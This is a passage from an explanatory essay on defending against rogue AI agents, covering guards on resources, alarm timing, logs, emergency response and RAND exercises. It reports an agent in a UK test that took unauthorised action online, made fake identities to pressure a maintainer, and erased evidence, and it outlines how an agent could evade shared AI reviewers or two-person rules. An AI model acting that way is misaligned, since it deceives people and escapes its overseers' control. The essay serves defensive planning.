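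A guard may be a person, a company or another AI system, and each has its own weaknesses. People can give in to pressure, but they can also resist it. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute had switched off some safeguards and allowed internet access, so its figures don't measure how ordinary products behave.

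According to The Record, the agent timed its fake endorsements to look like independent opinions. A rule requiring two people to approve a change gives little protection if one agent can pose as both. The rule needs a check that the approvers are separate people, which again depends on the guard on credentials.

A company that acts as a guard also wants to keep its customers and hold down its costs. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States to failures in its controls on money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors said the bank had left most of its transactions unmonitored for years, and that one laundering network moved more than $470 million through the bank and gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. These motives can weaken many guards at once, because cloud companies, banks and DNA suppliers all compete for customers.

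An AI system that reviews requests doesn't get tired or take bribes, and defenders may need such systems to handle the volume. The danger is that many guards would use the same one. If a false story fools one in ten suppliers that use their own staff, an agent that tells it to 100 of them would get about 10 sales. If all 100 rely on the same AI model, the story will probably fool nearly all of them or nearly none. The agent could also practise on a copy of the model to find a story that works, and no supplier would see the failed attempts.

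### What partial guards still buy

A guard that can't stop every attempt may still limit the size of a plan. Suppose each attempt to open an account has a 10% chance of success and a 1% chance of raising an alarm that ends the whole effort. An agent that needs one account has a 10/11 chance, or about 91%, of getting it before an alarm. If it needs 100 accounts, the chance falls to (10/11)¹⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 14,000. Partial guards therefore work much better against a plan that needs many accounts than against one that needs a single account.

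Delay helps defenders less when it comes before an alarm. Designers of security for nuclear sites count the time an intruder spends cutting through a wall only if a sensor has already alerted the guards, and the same reasoning applies to an AI agent's plan. Suppose the plan needs 10 days to open accounts, 20 days to obtain materials and 5 days for the final step, and defenders need 7 days to respond to an alarm. An alarm at the start of the second stage leaves 25 days, which is enough, but one at the start of the final step leaves only 5. Adding a month to the time needed to open accounts would change neither result, but adding three days to the final step would give defenders enough time to respond to the late alarm.

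A record that the agent can't edit lets defenders work out what happened and close the gap the agent used. When a user publicly identified the malicious code in the British test, the agent rewrote the project's history to remove the evidence. In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test very capable agents. According to Lebanon24's Arabic news report *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, the guidance recommends tamper-resistant logs that agents cannot reach. It also recommends recording refused actions. Those may be the most useful entries, because an agent that has just failed at one guard may be about to try another.

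### Responding after the alarm

Guards may sometimes fail, so defenders can also prepare to detect and stop a rogue agent that gets past them. Governments have started to plan for this. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

Detection prevents a catastrophe only if

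time to detect + time to respond < time until the harm is irreversible,

with the times to detection and to irreversible harm counted from the moment the agent begins, and the response time counted from detection. After noticing unusual data transfers on 28 July, the British institute stopped its tests and isolated the machines within an hour, as Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* recounts. That was fast, but the institute owned the test and could switch it off. An agent spread over many companies' servers would take longer to remove, and nobody could recall a released pathogen however quickly the alarm sounded.

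*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) finds gaps in detection and response. Governments and developers have no agreed list of warning signs, and developers' safety plans have no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. Guards on resources therefore help even when they can't prevent an incident, because they leave responders less to find and shut down.

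Responders often rely on the same controls that failed to prevent the incident. The US guidance includes isolating affected systems and revoking credentials, according to the Russian news report *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026). If the agent has broken into the system that issues credentials, it may be able to replace any that defenders cancel, so one breach can defeat both the guards and the response.

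RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise tested how officials might decide how to respond to a fictional cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, participants learn that AI agents acting on their own carried it out. By then the agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

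Smith and colleagues report that the best response depended on who was to blame, and that choosing one option ruled out the others. If China had attacked, participants wanted to move forces towards the Taiwan Strait, but if a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. Some measures made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and better defending critical infrastructure. Participants doubted that the US government could shut down dangerous machines selectively, and many thought an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible.

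That pessimism partly reflects the scenario, in which the agents had spread worldwide before anyone identified them. About two-thirds of the 50 participants were analysts, not current or former officials. Four runs of a two-hour exercise can't show how a real government would perform, but they give a plausible example of how a week could pass between an attack and the right response. Participants also wanted backup systems and secure communications, which have to be in place before the crisis.

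Once an agent has spread that far, the remaining options are poor. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three that the United States might attempt alone:

- Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Covering a tenth of the world's land at high strength would take about 150 of them. Buildings would shield many computers, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.
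- Shutting down the internet would hinder the agent's copies, but the network has many redundant connections, and hospitals, banks and the defenders themselves rely on it.
- Releasing another AI program to hunt the first is an untested idea, and people might lose control of the hunter too.

Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable, so preventing the situation matters most. The paper leaves out smaller measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres. Those would be more useful early on, when the agent is in only a few places.

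### How much foresight is still needed

Besides setting thresholds, defenders have to decide in advance which resources to guard and which combinations of permissions to forbid. Such bans are common in accounting, where the employee who approves a payment should not also be able to send it. Defenders might similarly forbid an AI agent from having both the authority to order DNA and control of a laboratory that can use it.

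Fifty kinds of permission can be combined into 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Nobody will examine all of them closely, so defenders have to start with the ones that look dangerous, which means imagining what an agent could do with them. They also have to estimate how quickly each kind of harm becomes irreversible to know whether an alarm will come in time.

Guarding chokepoints is easier than predicting plans. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* notes that analysts can often warn of a class of threat without knowing how to create it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) takes pandemic planning and counter-terrorism as models because both prepare for threats whose exact nature or timing is unknown.

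Pandemic planning also shows how a class can be too narrow. Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19 concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its 2011 strategy concentrated on influenza, and the inquiry faulted it for giving too little thought to preventing the disease from spreading. Some of the preparations, such as stocks of protective equipment, were useful anyway. A chip limit meant to stop plans that need thousands of copies of an AI could fail in the same way, since it would do little against a plan that needs only one.
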